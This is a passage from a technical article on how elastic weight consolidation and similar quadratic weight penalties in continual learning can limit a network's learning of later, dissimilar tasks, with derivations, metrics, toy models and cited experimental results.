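# When elastic weight consolidation and similar weight penalties hinder learning of dissimilar later tasks

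## Elastic weight consolidation and how adaptation is measured

Continual learning studies how a machine learning model can learn several tasks one after another, usually without going back to the data from earlier tasks. Neural networks do this badly because training on a second task changes the weights (the adjustable numbers on the connections between units) that the first task relied on. Performance on the first task then often collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. One family of remedies, called weight penalties, adds a term to the training loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that grows as weights move away from their old values. Elastic weight consolidation, or EWC, is the best known of these.

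Weight penalties may limit how much a model can learn from a new task, because they keep its weights from moving far. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between stability, meaning how much of the old performance survives, and plasticity, meaning how well the model learns the new task, in which too much of one compromises the other. It is less obvious whether the penalty hinders learning more when the new task differs from the old ones. Answering that requires a careful account of what the penalty does and how to measure its effect on new learning.

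### The EWC loss

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced EWC; the journal version followed in 2017. Suppose a network has finished task A with weights $\theta^*_A$ and must now learn task B. EWC trains it to minimise

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

The first term, $L_B$, is the ordinary loss on task B. The sum penalizes every weight in the network for the squared distance between its current value and its value after task A, called the anchor. The importance weight $F_i$ sets how strongly the penalty holds weight $i$, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ multiplies the whole sum to set how much task A counts against task B. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to springs that tie the weights to the anchor, with stiffer springs on the weights that matter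 most to task A. A weight with an importance of 0.1 can move ten times as far as one with an importance of 10 for the same penalty. Later tasks add further penalties, and a derivation in *NORACL* (2026) suggests that the share of new information entering a network of fixed size then falls as one over the number of tasks.

The quadratic form comes from Bayes' rule. Treat the weights as uncertain, and ask which values are most probable given the data of both tasks, $D_A$ and $D_B$. If the two datasets are independent,

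$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. Everything task A has to contribute therefore sits in the middle term, the posterior: the probability distribution over the weights after task A. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real network. EWC instead expands its logarithm around the peak, which it takes to be $\theta^*_A$. The slope at a peak is zero, so the first term that matters is quadratic, and a log-probability that is quadratic in the weights belongs to a Gaussian. The Gaussian's centre is the anchor. Its precision (the inverse of its variance) is the curvature at the peak, for which EWC substitutes the Fisher information, keeping only the diagonal entries:

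$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{A,i})^2$$

Reversing the signs gives the penalty without $\lambda$. Aich (2021) sets out the full derivation in *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)* and adds $\lambda$ only at the end, to control the trade-off between the two tasks.

The derivation is for the best weights for A and B together, so even an exact version would sacrifice some performance on B whenever the two tasks favor different weights. The diagonal approximation restricts learning further because it leaves out how weights act in combination. For example, if two weights affect the output only through their sum, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount would leave task A unaffected, but the diagonal approximation would still penalize both changes.

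### How good is the Fisher information as a guide?

The diagonal Fisher entry for a weight is an average of squared gradients:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\theta^*_A}(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta = \theta^*_A}$$

Here $x$ runs over the old inputs and $y$ over the answers to which the trained network assigns some probability. A large value means a small change in the weight would noticeably shift the network's predictions.

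Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested how well Fisher information identifies important weights by adding random noise to the weights of a network that had learned a single Atari game. Noise that mostly spared the high-Fisher weights did less damage than uniform noise, so Fisher information does give some indication of which weights matter. But noise confined to directions that should have no effect, according to the Fisher information, did as much damage as the noise that mostly spared high-Fisher weights. They concluded that the method is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

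Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, identify another way the penalty can end up too weak. In the final layer of a classifier, the gradient contains the difference between the predicted probability of a class and the correct value of 0 or 1. When a network classifies its training data with near certainty, that difference is almost zero, and the importance weights shrink with it.

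*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five ways of computing the diagonal of the Fisher information. On a benchmark that splits the ten image classes of CIFAR-10 into five tasks, the exact computation reached 84.9% final accuracy, a common shortcut that uses only the correct labels reached 83.3%, and training without a penalty reached 69.5%. On a similar benchmark of handwritten digits, the best accuracies barely differed, but one popular implementation needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. The same value of $\lambda$ in two papers may therefore correspond to penalties of very different strength.

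### Equal and unequal importance

Other weight penalties keep the quadratic form but calculate each weight's importance differently. Plain L2 regularisation towards the anchor gives every weight the same importance. Synaptic Intelligence (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017, *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*) divides a weight's contribution to the fall in the loss during earlier training by the squared distance the weight moved. Memory Aware Synapses (Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues, 2017, *Memory Aware Synapses*) measures how sensitive the network's output is to each weight, which requires no labels. Liu and Chang find that this last rule can be too restrictive because it may protect weights behind strongly negative class scores, which hardly affect the prediction, and so obstruct new learning for no benefit.

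From the start, the argument for protecting some weights more than others was that it preserves plasticity, the network's ability to learn new tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a series of tasks made from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network learned task B but forgot task A. A plain L2 penalty preserved much more of task A, but the network could not learn task B properly, because protecting all weights equally left "little spare capacity for learning on B". With EWC, the network learned task B well and retained task A.

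The paper that introduced EWC already warned that a weight penalty can block learning of the second task. It proposed applying the penalty selectively, on the premise that large networks have many weight settings that perform equally well, so a good setting for B is likely to lie near the anchor. This premise doesn't guarantee a nearby setting, or establish how near it will be when B is very unlike A. A 2025 student replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues, also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found that EWC's better retention of the first task sometimes came with slightly poorer learning of later ones.

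### Measures of stability and adaptation

Let $a_{k,j}$ be the accuracy on task $j$ after the network has trained on tasks 1 to $k$ in order. The usual headline figure is the average over all tasks so far:

$$A_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} a_{k,j}$$

Stability is the easier half to measure. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, define the forgetting of an earlier task as the best accuracy the network ever had on it minus its accuracy now:

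$$f_j^k = \max_{l<k} a_{l,j} - a_{k,j}$$

Plasticity needs a comparison, because a low score on a new task may only mean that the task is hard. One option is a ratio to a reference model that learns the same task without the constraint:

$$P_k = \frac{a_{k,k}}{a_k^{\text{ref}}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the penalty did not reduce accuracy. How low the ratio can fall depends on chance performance. On a two-class task, a network that has learned nothing still gets about half the answers right, so its ratio will not fall much below 0.5.

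Chaudhry and colleagues use a difference instead, which they call intransigence:

$$I_k = a_k^* - a_{k,k}$$

Here $a_k^*$ is the accuracy on task $k$ of a reference model trained on the data of all $k$ tasks at once. Higher intransigence means worse learning of the new task.

Forward transfer, the effect of earlier tasks on a later one, has two incompatible definitions. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, take the accuracy on a task just before the network trains on it and subtract the accuracy of a randomly initialised network, $a_{k-1,k} - b_k$. Wang and colleagues cite that paper but give a formula that compares accuracy after training with that of a separate model trained on the task alone, $a_{k,k} - \tilde{a}_k$. Both versions average over tasks. Only the second directly bears on whether a penalty hinders learning. *Continual Deep Learning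 by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) uses it and reports 0.17 ± 0.9 percentage points for EWC on a sequence of CIFAR image tasks. On balance, EWC neither helped nor hurt there, though a figure near zero could also mean that useful old features offset a harmful penalty.

The measures can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A network trained on task A reaches 95% accuracy. Before any training on task B, it scores 12% on B, against 10% for a network with random weights. After training on B with a penalty, it scores 94% on A and 76% on B. Without the penalty, it would score 50% on A and 95% on B. A new network scores 94% on B when trained on B alone, and 96% when trained on both tasks together.

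- Average accuracy: 85% with the penalty, 72.5% without.
- Forgetting of A: 0.01 with the penalty, 0.45 without.
- Plasticity ratio on B: 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.80.
- Intransigence on B: 0.96 − 0.76 = 0.20.
- Forward transfer on B: +0.02 by the before-training definition, −0.18 by the after-training one.

The penalised network has a clearly higher average accuracy, even though it lost a fifth of what it could have achieved on B. Averaging can hide even larger failures in longer sequences. With ten tasks, a network that keeps 95% accuracy on nine and learns nothing of the tenth, scoring 10%, still averages 86.5%. Reporting the mean accuracy on each task immediately after training on it, as *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) does, is a partial safeguard. This needs no reference model, but it cannot distinguish a hard task from a network too constrained to learn it.

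### Shared and task-specific output layers

Results also depend heavily on the network's output layer. With task-specific output layers ("multi-head"), each task has its own final layer, and the network is given each image's task at test time. After five tasks of two digits each, it only has to choose between two digits, such as 8 and 9. With a shared output layer ("single-head"), it must choose among all ten digits without knowing the task. Chaudhry and colleagues tested both versions, using a more efficient variant of EWC that performed at least as well as the original. Forgetting is averaged over the earlier tasks, and intransigence is measured on the last task.

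| Tasks | Output layer | Training | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 tasks | Task-specific | No penalty | 90.3% | 0.12 | 0.0007 |
| | | EWC | 99.3% | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| | Shared | No penalty | 38.0% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| | | EWC | 55.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Task-specific | No penalty | 44.4% | 0.36 | 0.02 |
| | | EWC | 72.8% | 0.001 | 0.07 |
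| | Shared | No penalty | 10.2% | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| | | EWC | 23.1% | 0.03 | 0.17 |

EWC raised both average accuracy and intransigence in all four settings. The most extreme case was MNIST with a shared output layer, where average accuracy rose by 18 points but the network scored 77 points below the reference on the newest pair of digits.

The penalty accounts for only part of the 77 points. A network that trains on 8s and 9s alone never has to tell them from the earlier digits, and that difficulty exists without any penalty. When Chaudhry and colleagues let the network keep ten stored examples of each earlier digit, intransigence fell to 0.22 with EWC and to 0.03 without it. The remaining 19-point gap is a fairer estimate of how much the penalty hindered learning in that setting. Shuffled-pixel MNIST avoids this complication because, although its tasks share an output layer, they all use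 the same ten labels.

### Three different claims about lost plasticity

Saying that a penalty "reduces plasticity" can mean that it lowers the best result the network can reach on the new task. The minimum of the combined loss generally lies between the anchor and the weights that would suit task B best, so performance on B may stay below what the network could reach without the penalty, however long training lasts. Zenke and colleagues acknowledge that under their own method, performance on the second task will "almost inevitably" drop, though perhaps by a negligible amount. Testing this claim requires training the penalised and unpenalised networks until neither improves.

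Hindered learning can also mean that the network learns more slowly. *How do Quadratic Regularizers Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lubana, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) shows that each training step under a quadratic penalty pulls a weight part of the way back to its anchor, which over many steps acts like a lower learning rate for important weights. If slowness were the only problem, more training would fix it, and it would show up in accuracy during training but not in final accuracy. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) therefore averages accuracy over the successive batches of a task. Experiments that show the network each example only once, such as those of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, cannot by themselves distinguish slow learning from a limit on the accuracy the network can reach.

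Long training can reduce a network's ability to learn even without a penalty. *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) tracks this loss through measures such as the share of units that still respond to inputs, the variety of the internal representations and the growth of the weights. To check whether the penalty is responsible for poor learning, researchers can keep the current weights, remove the penalty and train on the new task. If the network still learns poorly, something other than the penalty is holding it back. This unpenalised copy is a better reference for isolating the penalty's effect than a freshly initialised network, which lacks all the other changes that earlier training made.

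A poor new-task score at a very large $\lambda$ may also reflect unstable training more than excessive protection. When the product of the learning rate, $\lambda$ and a weight's importance exceeds 1, each step moves the weight past its anchor. Lubana and colleagues found that five such weights out of 1.2 million were enough to make EWC training unstable, and Loke and colleagues also saw training diverge at high penalty strengths.

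### Two ways for tasks to differ

"Dissimilar", like "plasticity", needs a careful definition, because tasks can differ in their features or their rules. Feature similarity is the extent to which two tasks rely on the same features of the input. Judging whether a tomato is ripe and judging whether a strawberry is ripe both rely on colour, so their feature similarity is high. Judging a melon by knocking on it relies on sound, so it has low feature similarity to the other two. Rule similarity is the extent to which two tasks require the same outputs from the same features. A British driver in France sees familiar lanes, junctions and oncoming cars but has to keep to the other side of the road, so driving in the two countries has high feature similarity but low rule similarity.

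The standard benchmarks differ in roughly this way. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato describe the inputs of shuffled-pixel MNIST as unrelated across tasks, while tasks cut from CIFAR-100 have similar inputs but require different outputs. The CIFAR-100 tasks match the idea of rule similarity only loosely, because new classes come with new images and don't just reverse the answers to old ones.

The similarity between two tasks can also vary from layer to layer within a network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how much the Fisher information of two shuffled-pixel tasks overlapped in each layer. When the shuffle covered only a small square in the middle of the image, the two tasks depended on similar weights throughout the network. When it covered almost the whole image, the early layers used largely separate weights for the two tasks. The digit labels were the same in both tasks, and the layers near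 the output still shared weights.

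## How a quadratic penalty limits learning of the next task

A model with a single weight is enough to show how the cost of a penalty depends on the distance between tasks. Suppose that training on task A has left the weight at the anchor $a$, and that task B has its lowest loss at $b$. Near its minimum a smooth loss is roughly a parabola, so let the new loss be $\frac{1}{2}h(\theta-b)^2$, where the curvature $h$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from $b$. With the penalty, training minimises

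$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}h(\theta-b)^2 + \frac{1}{2}\lambda F(\theta-a)^2$$

The slope of this loss is $h(\theta-b)+\lambda F(\theta-a)$, and setting it to zero gives

$$\hat\theta = \frac{hb+\lambda F a}{h+\lambda F}$$

The solution is a weighted average of $a$ and $b$. Training moves the weight a fraction $h/(h+\lambda F)$ of the way to $b$, and the new-task loss that remains is

$$L_B(\hat\theta) = \frac{1}{2}h\left(\frac{\lambda F}{h+\lambda F}\right)^2(b-a)^2$$

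Without the penalty it would be zero.

If $h=\lambda F=1$, $a=0$ and $b=1$, the weight stops at 0.5 and the new loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. If $b=4$ instead, the weight stops at 2 and the loss falls from 8 to 2. In both cases the weight covers half the distance and the loss falls by three quarters, but the remaining loss grows with the square of the distance, so it is sixteen times as large for the more distant task. Whether the penalty hinders that task more therefore depends on whether the remaining loss is measured as a share of the initial loss or in absolute terms. The absolute loss can determine whether the model is usable. For example, if both tasks need a loss below 0.5, the model learns only the nearer one.

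### Why distance alone is no reason to relax the penalty

If the old loss is a parabola with curvature $H$, the $\lambda$ that minimises the sum of the two tasks' losses is the same for a distant task as for a near one. Moving the weight from $a$ to $\theta$ raises the old loss by $\frac{1}{2}H(\theta-a)^2$. When $\lambda F=H$, the penalty equals this rise, so minimising the penalised loss is the same as minimising the summed loss, whatever the value of $b-a$.

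Relaxing the penalty for the distant task increases the total loss on the two tasks. With $H=1$ and $b=4$, the matching penalty leaves a loss of 2 on each task, 4 in total. Cutting $\lambda F$ from 1 to 0.25 moves the weight to 3.2, which lowers the new loss to 0.32 but raises the old one to 5.12, for a total of 5.44. The same cut at $b=1$ raises the total from 0.25 to 0.34. Both are increases of 36%, so a badly chosen penalty strength adds more loss in absolute terms when the tasks are far apart.

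This conclusion depends on the goal. If task B matters twice as much as task A, the best $\lambda F$ is $H/2$, regardless of the distance between the tasks. But if task B must reach a fixed loss, the distance matters. When $b=4$, reducing task B's loss to 0.5 requires a $\lambda F$ of at most 1/3, which raises task A's loss to at least 4.5.

Heckel (2021), in *Provable Continual Learning via Sketched Jacobian Approximations*, proves the general version for models whose output is linear in their weights. With squared-error loss, the full curvature matrix as the penalty and $\lambda=1$, learning the tasks in sequence gives exactly the same model as training on all their data at once, however different the tasks are. For large networks, though, the full matrix takes more memory than the old data would. *Memory-Statistics Tradeoff in Continual Learning with Structural Regularization* finds that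 a penalty that accounts for curvature can perform comparably to joint training, and that storing more vectors to describe the curvature reduces the error.

A solution that matches joint training can still perform poorly on both tasks. Suppose the model multiplies its input by $\theta$, task A requires the input itself as output, and task B requires its negative, so that $a=1$ and $b=-1$. With equal curvatures, the compromise is $\theta=0$, as it would be under joint training. The model then outputs zero for every input and is useless for both tasks. A poor score on the new task therefore doesn't prove that the penalty is too strong, since the tasks may require incompatible values of the same weight.

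### Distance in directions that matter

With more than one weight, the total distance the weights must move is a poor predictor of how much the penalty limits learning of the new task. Suppose there are two weights and the old loss, $\frac{1}{2}\theta_1^2$, depends only on the first. The anchor is at (0, 0), the new loss has a curvature of 1 in both directions, and the penalty matches the old loss.

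| Best weights for task B | Distance from anchor | Weights after training | New loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| (0, 4) | 4 | (0, 4) | 0 |
| (1, 10) | 10.05 | (0.5, 10) | 0.125 |

The third task is the farthest from task A, yet it loses far less performance than the first because only changes to the first weight conflict with task A. The second weight can change by any amount without penalty.

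Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Global continual learning*, prove a many-weight version of this. If each earlier solution is a minimum and the quadratic approximation is accurate, a network that has forgotten nothing so far will continue to forget nothing as long as its weights move only in directions where the earlier losses are flat. There seem to be many such directions. The researchers cite theory for deep linear networks in which the number of curved directions is on the order of the square root of the number of weights, which would be around a thousand for a network with a million weights. This gives some support to EWC's premise that a large network has room for a second task.

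Being free to move the weights in flat directions helps only if task B can be learned by moving them that way. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured the overlap between two very different shuffled-digit tasks and found that they still shared weights near the output, so the important directions can coincide even when the inputs look unrelated.

### When the quadratic misstates the old loss

Everything so far assumes that the penalty accurately measures how much the old loss rises as the weights move away from the anchor. But the quadratic describes the old loss only near the anchor, and a dissimilar task may pull the weights well beyond that region. The result then depends on the shape of the true loss. The table below keeps $h=\lambda F=1$ and $a=0$, and compares the weight obtained with the penalty to the weight that minimises the true sum of losses.

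| True old loss | $b$ | Weight under the penalty | Best weight for the true sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ everywhere | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2$ up to $\theta=2$, then flat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| $\frac{1}{2}\theta^2+\frac{1}{4}\theta^4$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| | 4 | 2 | 1.18 |

For the near task, the penalty is right or nearly right in all three cases. For the distant task, it can be badly wrong. It is too strong if the old loss levels off, because moving all the way to $b$ then adds little to that loss, and too weak if the old loss steepens. So there can be a good reason to change the penalty's strength for a distant task, but that reason is the error in the approximation, and correcting it sometimes means making the penalty stronger.

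Researchers partly know how far the approximation holds in real networks. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Towards guarantees for parameter isolation in continual learning*, trained a network on five tasks of rotated digits. The network was small enough for them to compute its full curvature matrix, and they used the slope and curvature at each old solution to predict how much the old loss would rise. At a low learning rate, the weights ended up 1.23 from the old solution on average, and the old loss rose by 0.30. The prediction was off by 0.15, half of the true rise. At a high learning rate, the distance was 8.19 and the old loss rose by 2.26. The prediction was off by 1.55, about two thirds of the true rise.

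Even the short-distance figure makes EWC look more accurate than it is, because the prediction included the slope at the anchor, which EWC assumes is zero. When the researchers dropped the slope, the short-distance error increased to 0.26, almost as large as the rise being predicted. At the longer distance, dropping it made little difference. They report the size of the errors but not their sign, so these results do not show whether a penalty on distant tasks tends to be too strong or too weak.

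In their 2024 paper, Lanzillotta and colleagues were more optimistic about the quadratic approximation. They moved networks away from their CIFAR-10 solutions and found that the loss rose faster along the most curved directions than along random ones until the distance reached about 1,000. They inferred that the approximation is reasonably accurate over a large region. This is a lenient test, because a direction can stay steeper than average long after the loss has stopped following a parabola. They also raised the learning rate to push successive solutions further apart. On 20 tasks of rotated digits, raising the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 increased forgetting under EWC from 15.4 to 22.6 percentage points. But forgetting rose by almost as much, from 2.6 to 9.1 points, in a network that rehearsed stored old examples and used no quadratic penalty, so the approximation alone can't explain the increase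 under EWC.

The importance weights can also be wrong at the anchor itself, since they shrink when the network is confident about its old examples. *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) shows that the effect is uneven, because the correct-label shortcut weights each example by the squared size of its loss gradient. An example that the network classifies with 99% confidence counts for roughly a hundredth as much as one at 90%, though later training can still make the network forget it. Removing this weighting raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of objects, by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Tuning $\lambda$ scales all the importance weights by the same factor, so it can correct a uniform error but not errors in their relative sizes.

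Finally, because EWC's diagonal penalty treats weights separately, it can be too strong for one new task and too weak for another. Suppose again that two weights affect the old task only through their sum, with an old loss of $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2)^2$. The curvature is 1 for each weight, so the diagonal penalty is $\frac{1}{2}(\theta_1^2+\theta_2^2)$. If task B is best at (4, −4), the weights could move there without raising the old loss, but the penalty stops them at (2, −2), which leaves a new loss of 4 without lowering the old one. If task B is best at (4, 4), the penalty stops the weights at (2, 2), whereas the true sum of losses is lowest at about (1.33, 1.33). Task B's optimum is equally far from the old weights in both cases, and the importance weights are the same. Adjusting $\lambda$ doesn't always fix the problem either, as Heckel shows with classification problems on which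 EWC's error is at least 1.5 times the optimum at every $\lambda$.

### How important weights limit the learning rate

The solution $\hat\theta$ is where training ends up if it runs for long enough. How fast it gets there is a separate matter. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ updates the weight by

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\left[h(\theta_t-b)+\lambda F(\theta_t-a)\right]$$

Subtracting $\hat\theta$ from both sides gives

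$$\theta_{t+1}-\hat\theta = \left[1-\eta(h+\lambda F)\right](\theta_t-\hat\theta)$$

Each step multiplies the remaining error by the factor in brackets. The error shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

$$0 < \eta < \frac{2}{h+\lambda F}$$

With $h=1$ and no penalty, any learning rate below 2 works. With $\lambda F=999$ the limit is 0.002.

A small learning rate barely slows the important weight, which has little distance to cover and reaches its compromise value in one step at $\eta=0.001$. It does slow all the other weights that share the learning rate. A weight with zero importance and $h=1$ closes only a thousandth of its remaining gap per step, so it needs about 2,300 steps to close 90% of the initial gap, compared with a single step at a learning rate of 1. A few very important weights can therefore slow learning throughout the network, including in directions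 that don't affect the old task. This only matters when the penalty forces the learning rate below what the new task would have needed anyway.

Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018) report in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios* that, in their experiments, training accuracy tends to fall as the penalty comes to dominate the loss. Compensating with high learning rates and many passes through the data can make training diverge, they found. They trained for a small fixed number of passes instead, so a low new-task score in their results may partly reflect unfinished training.

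### Quadratic penalties as interpolation

Lubana and colleagues rearrange the same update, for a network of any size, as

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda F)\,\theta_t + \eta\lambda F\,a - \eta g_t$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of the new task's loss. The first two terms interpolate between the current weight and the anchor, moving the weight back by the fraction $\eta\lambda F$. Applying the update $n$ times from the anchor gives

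$$\theta_n = a - \eta\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}(1-\eta\lambda F)^{\,n-1-j}\,g_j$$

The penalty makes the effect of earlier gradients fade, so with $\eta\lambda F=0.1$, a gradient from 20 steps ago has only 12% of its original effect on the weight. The penalty only partly resembles a lower learning rate. Under a constant gradient $g$, a weight with a low learning rate would keep moving, whereas a penalised weight never gets further than $g/(\lambda F)$ from its anchor.

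*Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning over Small Non-I.I.D. Batches* (2019) uses a rule that, unlike a quadratic penalty, does lower the learning rate. It lowers each weight's learning rate as its importance rises, reaching zero for the most important weights, and has no pull towards the anchor. A weight of middling importance could therefore still reach $b$, given time. *Architect, Regularize and Replay (ARR)* (2023) notes that this rule tends to freeze the most important weights completely, while EWC moves them and then pulls them back.

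A weight starts to overshoot its anchor when $\eta\lambda F$ passes 1, but in the one-weight model the swings still die out until $\eta(h+\lambda F)$ reaches 2. Lubana and colleagues saw training become unstable almost as soon as $\eta\lambda F$ passed 1 for any weights, usually within the first ten steps. Five such weights were enough to destabilise EWC, and between 12 and 31 were enough for three other quadratic penalties. This is consistent with the one-weight model, since the largest of those values may have been well above 2. Capping every importance weight at $1/(\eta\lambda)$ restored stability, but network weights at the cap barely move from their anchors, so a very large $\lambda$ can freeze much of the network. *Empirical investigations on WVA structural issues* (2022) makes a smoother correction by dividing each importance weight by $1+\eta\lambda F$, so that the penalty can never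 pull a weight past its anchor.

Without such a correction, keeping every weight below the threshold requires $\lambda<1/(\eta F_{\max})$. The single largest importance weight then limits the penalty on the whole network, and weights with much lower importance are left almost free. In Lubana and colleagues' networks these were mostly in the deeper layers, where earlier research had located most forgetting. Their remedy splits each update in two: an ordinary gradient step on the new task, then a move towards the anchor by a fraction

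$$R = \frac{\sqrt{F_{\text{old}}}}{\sqrt{F_{\text{old}}}+\sqrt{F_{\text{new}}}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. A weight that matters more to the new task than to the old ones gets more freedom.

They compared the methods on three sets of photographs, each divided into tasks with their own output layers. They report final accuracy and forgetting. Adding the two gives roughly the network's best accuracy on each task, a fair measure of how well it learned the task. The table shows the best accuracy and then the final accuracy, in per cent.

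| Data | Passes | No penalty | EWC | Equal importance | EWC, split update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 64.4 → 55.3 | 64.6 → 62.5 | 64.1 → 63.9 | 63.9 → 63.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30 | 68.7 → 60.7 | 68.2 → 63.6 | 66.5 → 66.2 | 66.5 → 66.3 |
| Oxford-Flowers | 1 | 51.3 → 37.9 | 51.9 → 41.3 | 60.7 → 59.5 | 61.0 → 60.0 |
| Oxford-Flowers | 30 | 61.7 → 49.9 | 63.2 → 54.1 | 60.7 → 60.3 | 62.4 → 61.3 |
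| Caltech-256 | 1 | 46.3 → 40.1 | 47.5 → 41.9 | 57.0 → 55.1 | 57.6 → 56.2 |

The clearest sign of hindered learning is on CIFAR-100 after 30 passes, where the two most protective methods learned the tasks about two points less well than training without a penalty. After a single pass, when slow learning should do the most harm, the most protective methods learned almost as well as training without a penalty on CIFAR-100, and about ten points better on new tasks in the two smaller datasets. A likely explanation is that the network had already trained on the similar images of CIFAR-10, so it started with features that suited all the tasks, and the penalty stopped it from spoiling them. These experiments therefore test fairly similar tasks and don't show what happens when the old features are of no use.

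Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that giving all weights equal importance blocked learning of the second task, but here it gave higher final accuracy than ordinary EWC in every row. Heckel also used equal importance and got within two percentage points of joint training on ten shuffled-digit tasks, after tuning the penalty's strength separately for each layer's weights and biases. Equal importance may therefore have done worse for Kirkpatrick and colleagues partly because of how they set the penalty's strength.

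## Similarity of features and of rules in linear models

The one-weight model describes the difference between two tasks as a single distance, so it cannot show whether differences in features and differences in rules have different effects. *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) separates the two in a linear network simple enough to solve analytically.

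Each task begins with a set of hidden variables $s$, which stand for whatever underlies the data, such as the ripeness and size of a fruit. They generate both the network's input and the correct output. For task $k$,

$$x = A_k s, \qquad y^* = B_k s$$

The matrix $A_k$ determines how the input depends on the hidden variables, and $B_k$ determines how the correct output depends on them. The network receives $x$ but not $s$, and must learn a weight matrix $W$ for which $Wx$ matches $y^*$. There are $N_s$ hidden variables and $N_x$ inputs, and the theory assumes that $N_s$ is much smaller than $N_x$. Hiratani's simulations used $N_s = 30$ and $N_x = 3{,}000$.

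The entries of the matrices are random. Feature similarity, $\rho_a$, is the correlation between the entries of $A_1$ and $A_2$, and rule similarity, $\rho_b$, is the correlation between the entries of $B_1$ and $B_2$. Both range from 0 to 1. When $\rho_a=1$ and $\rho_b=0$, familiar inputs require unrelated outputs. When $\rho_a=0$ and $\rho_b=1$, the hidden variables appear in the input in a new way but determine the output as before.

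### Transfer and retention without a penalty

Errors in the model are mean squared errors, scaled so that a network with all its weights at zero has an error of 1 on either task. Hiratani defines transfer as 1 minus the error on task 2 after training on task 1 alone, and retention as 1 minus the error on task 1 after training on both. Without a penalty, they are

$$\text{transfer} = \rho_a(2\rho_b-\rho_a)$$

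$$\text{retention} = 1-\rho_a^2(1-2\rho_a\rho_b+\rho_a^2)$$

A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always outputting zero, and a negative value is worse than that.

Transfer here follows the before-training definition, so it does not measure how well the network can learn task 2. Without a penalty, the network in this model always learns task 2 perfectly, even when transfer is poor.

| Feature similarity $\rho_a$ | Rule similarity $\rho_b$ | Transfer | Retention |
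|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | any | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The worst case is familiar features with new outputs. After task 1, the network responds to task 2's inputs with approximately $\rho_a B_1 s$, which is task 1's answer scaled by the feature similarity. If the features are new, this response is close to zero and does no harm. If they are familiar, the network outputs task 1's answer at full strength. When the rules are also unrelated, its error on task 2 is 2, twice that of a network that outputs zero. Training on task 2 then has to overwrite the responses that are correct for task 1, so the error on task 1 also rises to 2.

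Greater similarity can reduce transfer or increase forgetting. For a given $\rho_b$, as $\rho_a$ increases, transfer peaks at $\rho_a=\rho_b$ and then falls, because the old answers grow stronger without becoming more correct. When the rules are identical, forgetting is worst at a feature similarity of 0.5. Goldfarb et al. (2024), in *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting*, also found the most forgetting at intermediate similarity, but only in models with far more weights than they need to fit the data. In models with few extra weights, forgetting fell steadily as similarity rose.

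### The error that a plain L2 penalty leaves

With a plain L2 penalty, the loss on task 2 is

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2}\lVert B_2-WA_2\rVert^2+\frac{N_x}{2N_s}\left(\frac{1}{\gamma}-1\right)\lVert W-W_1\rVert^2$$

where $W_1$ holds the weights after task 1 and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty: $\gamma=1$ means no penalty, and the penalty becomes infinitely strong as $\gamma$ approaches 0. In the earlier notation, with every importance weight equal to 1, $\lambda=(N_x/N_s)(1/\gamma-1)$.

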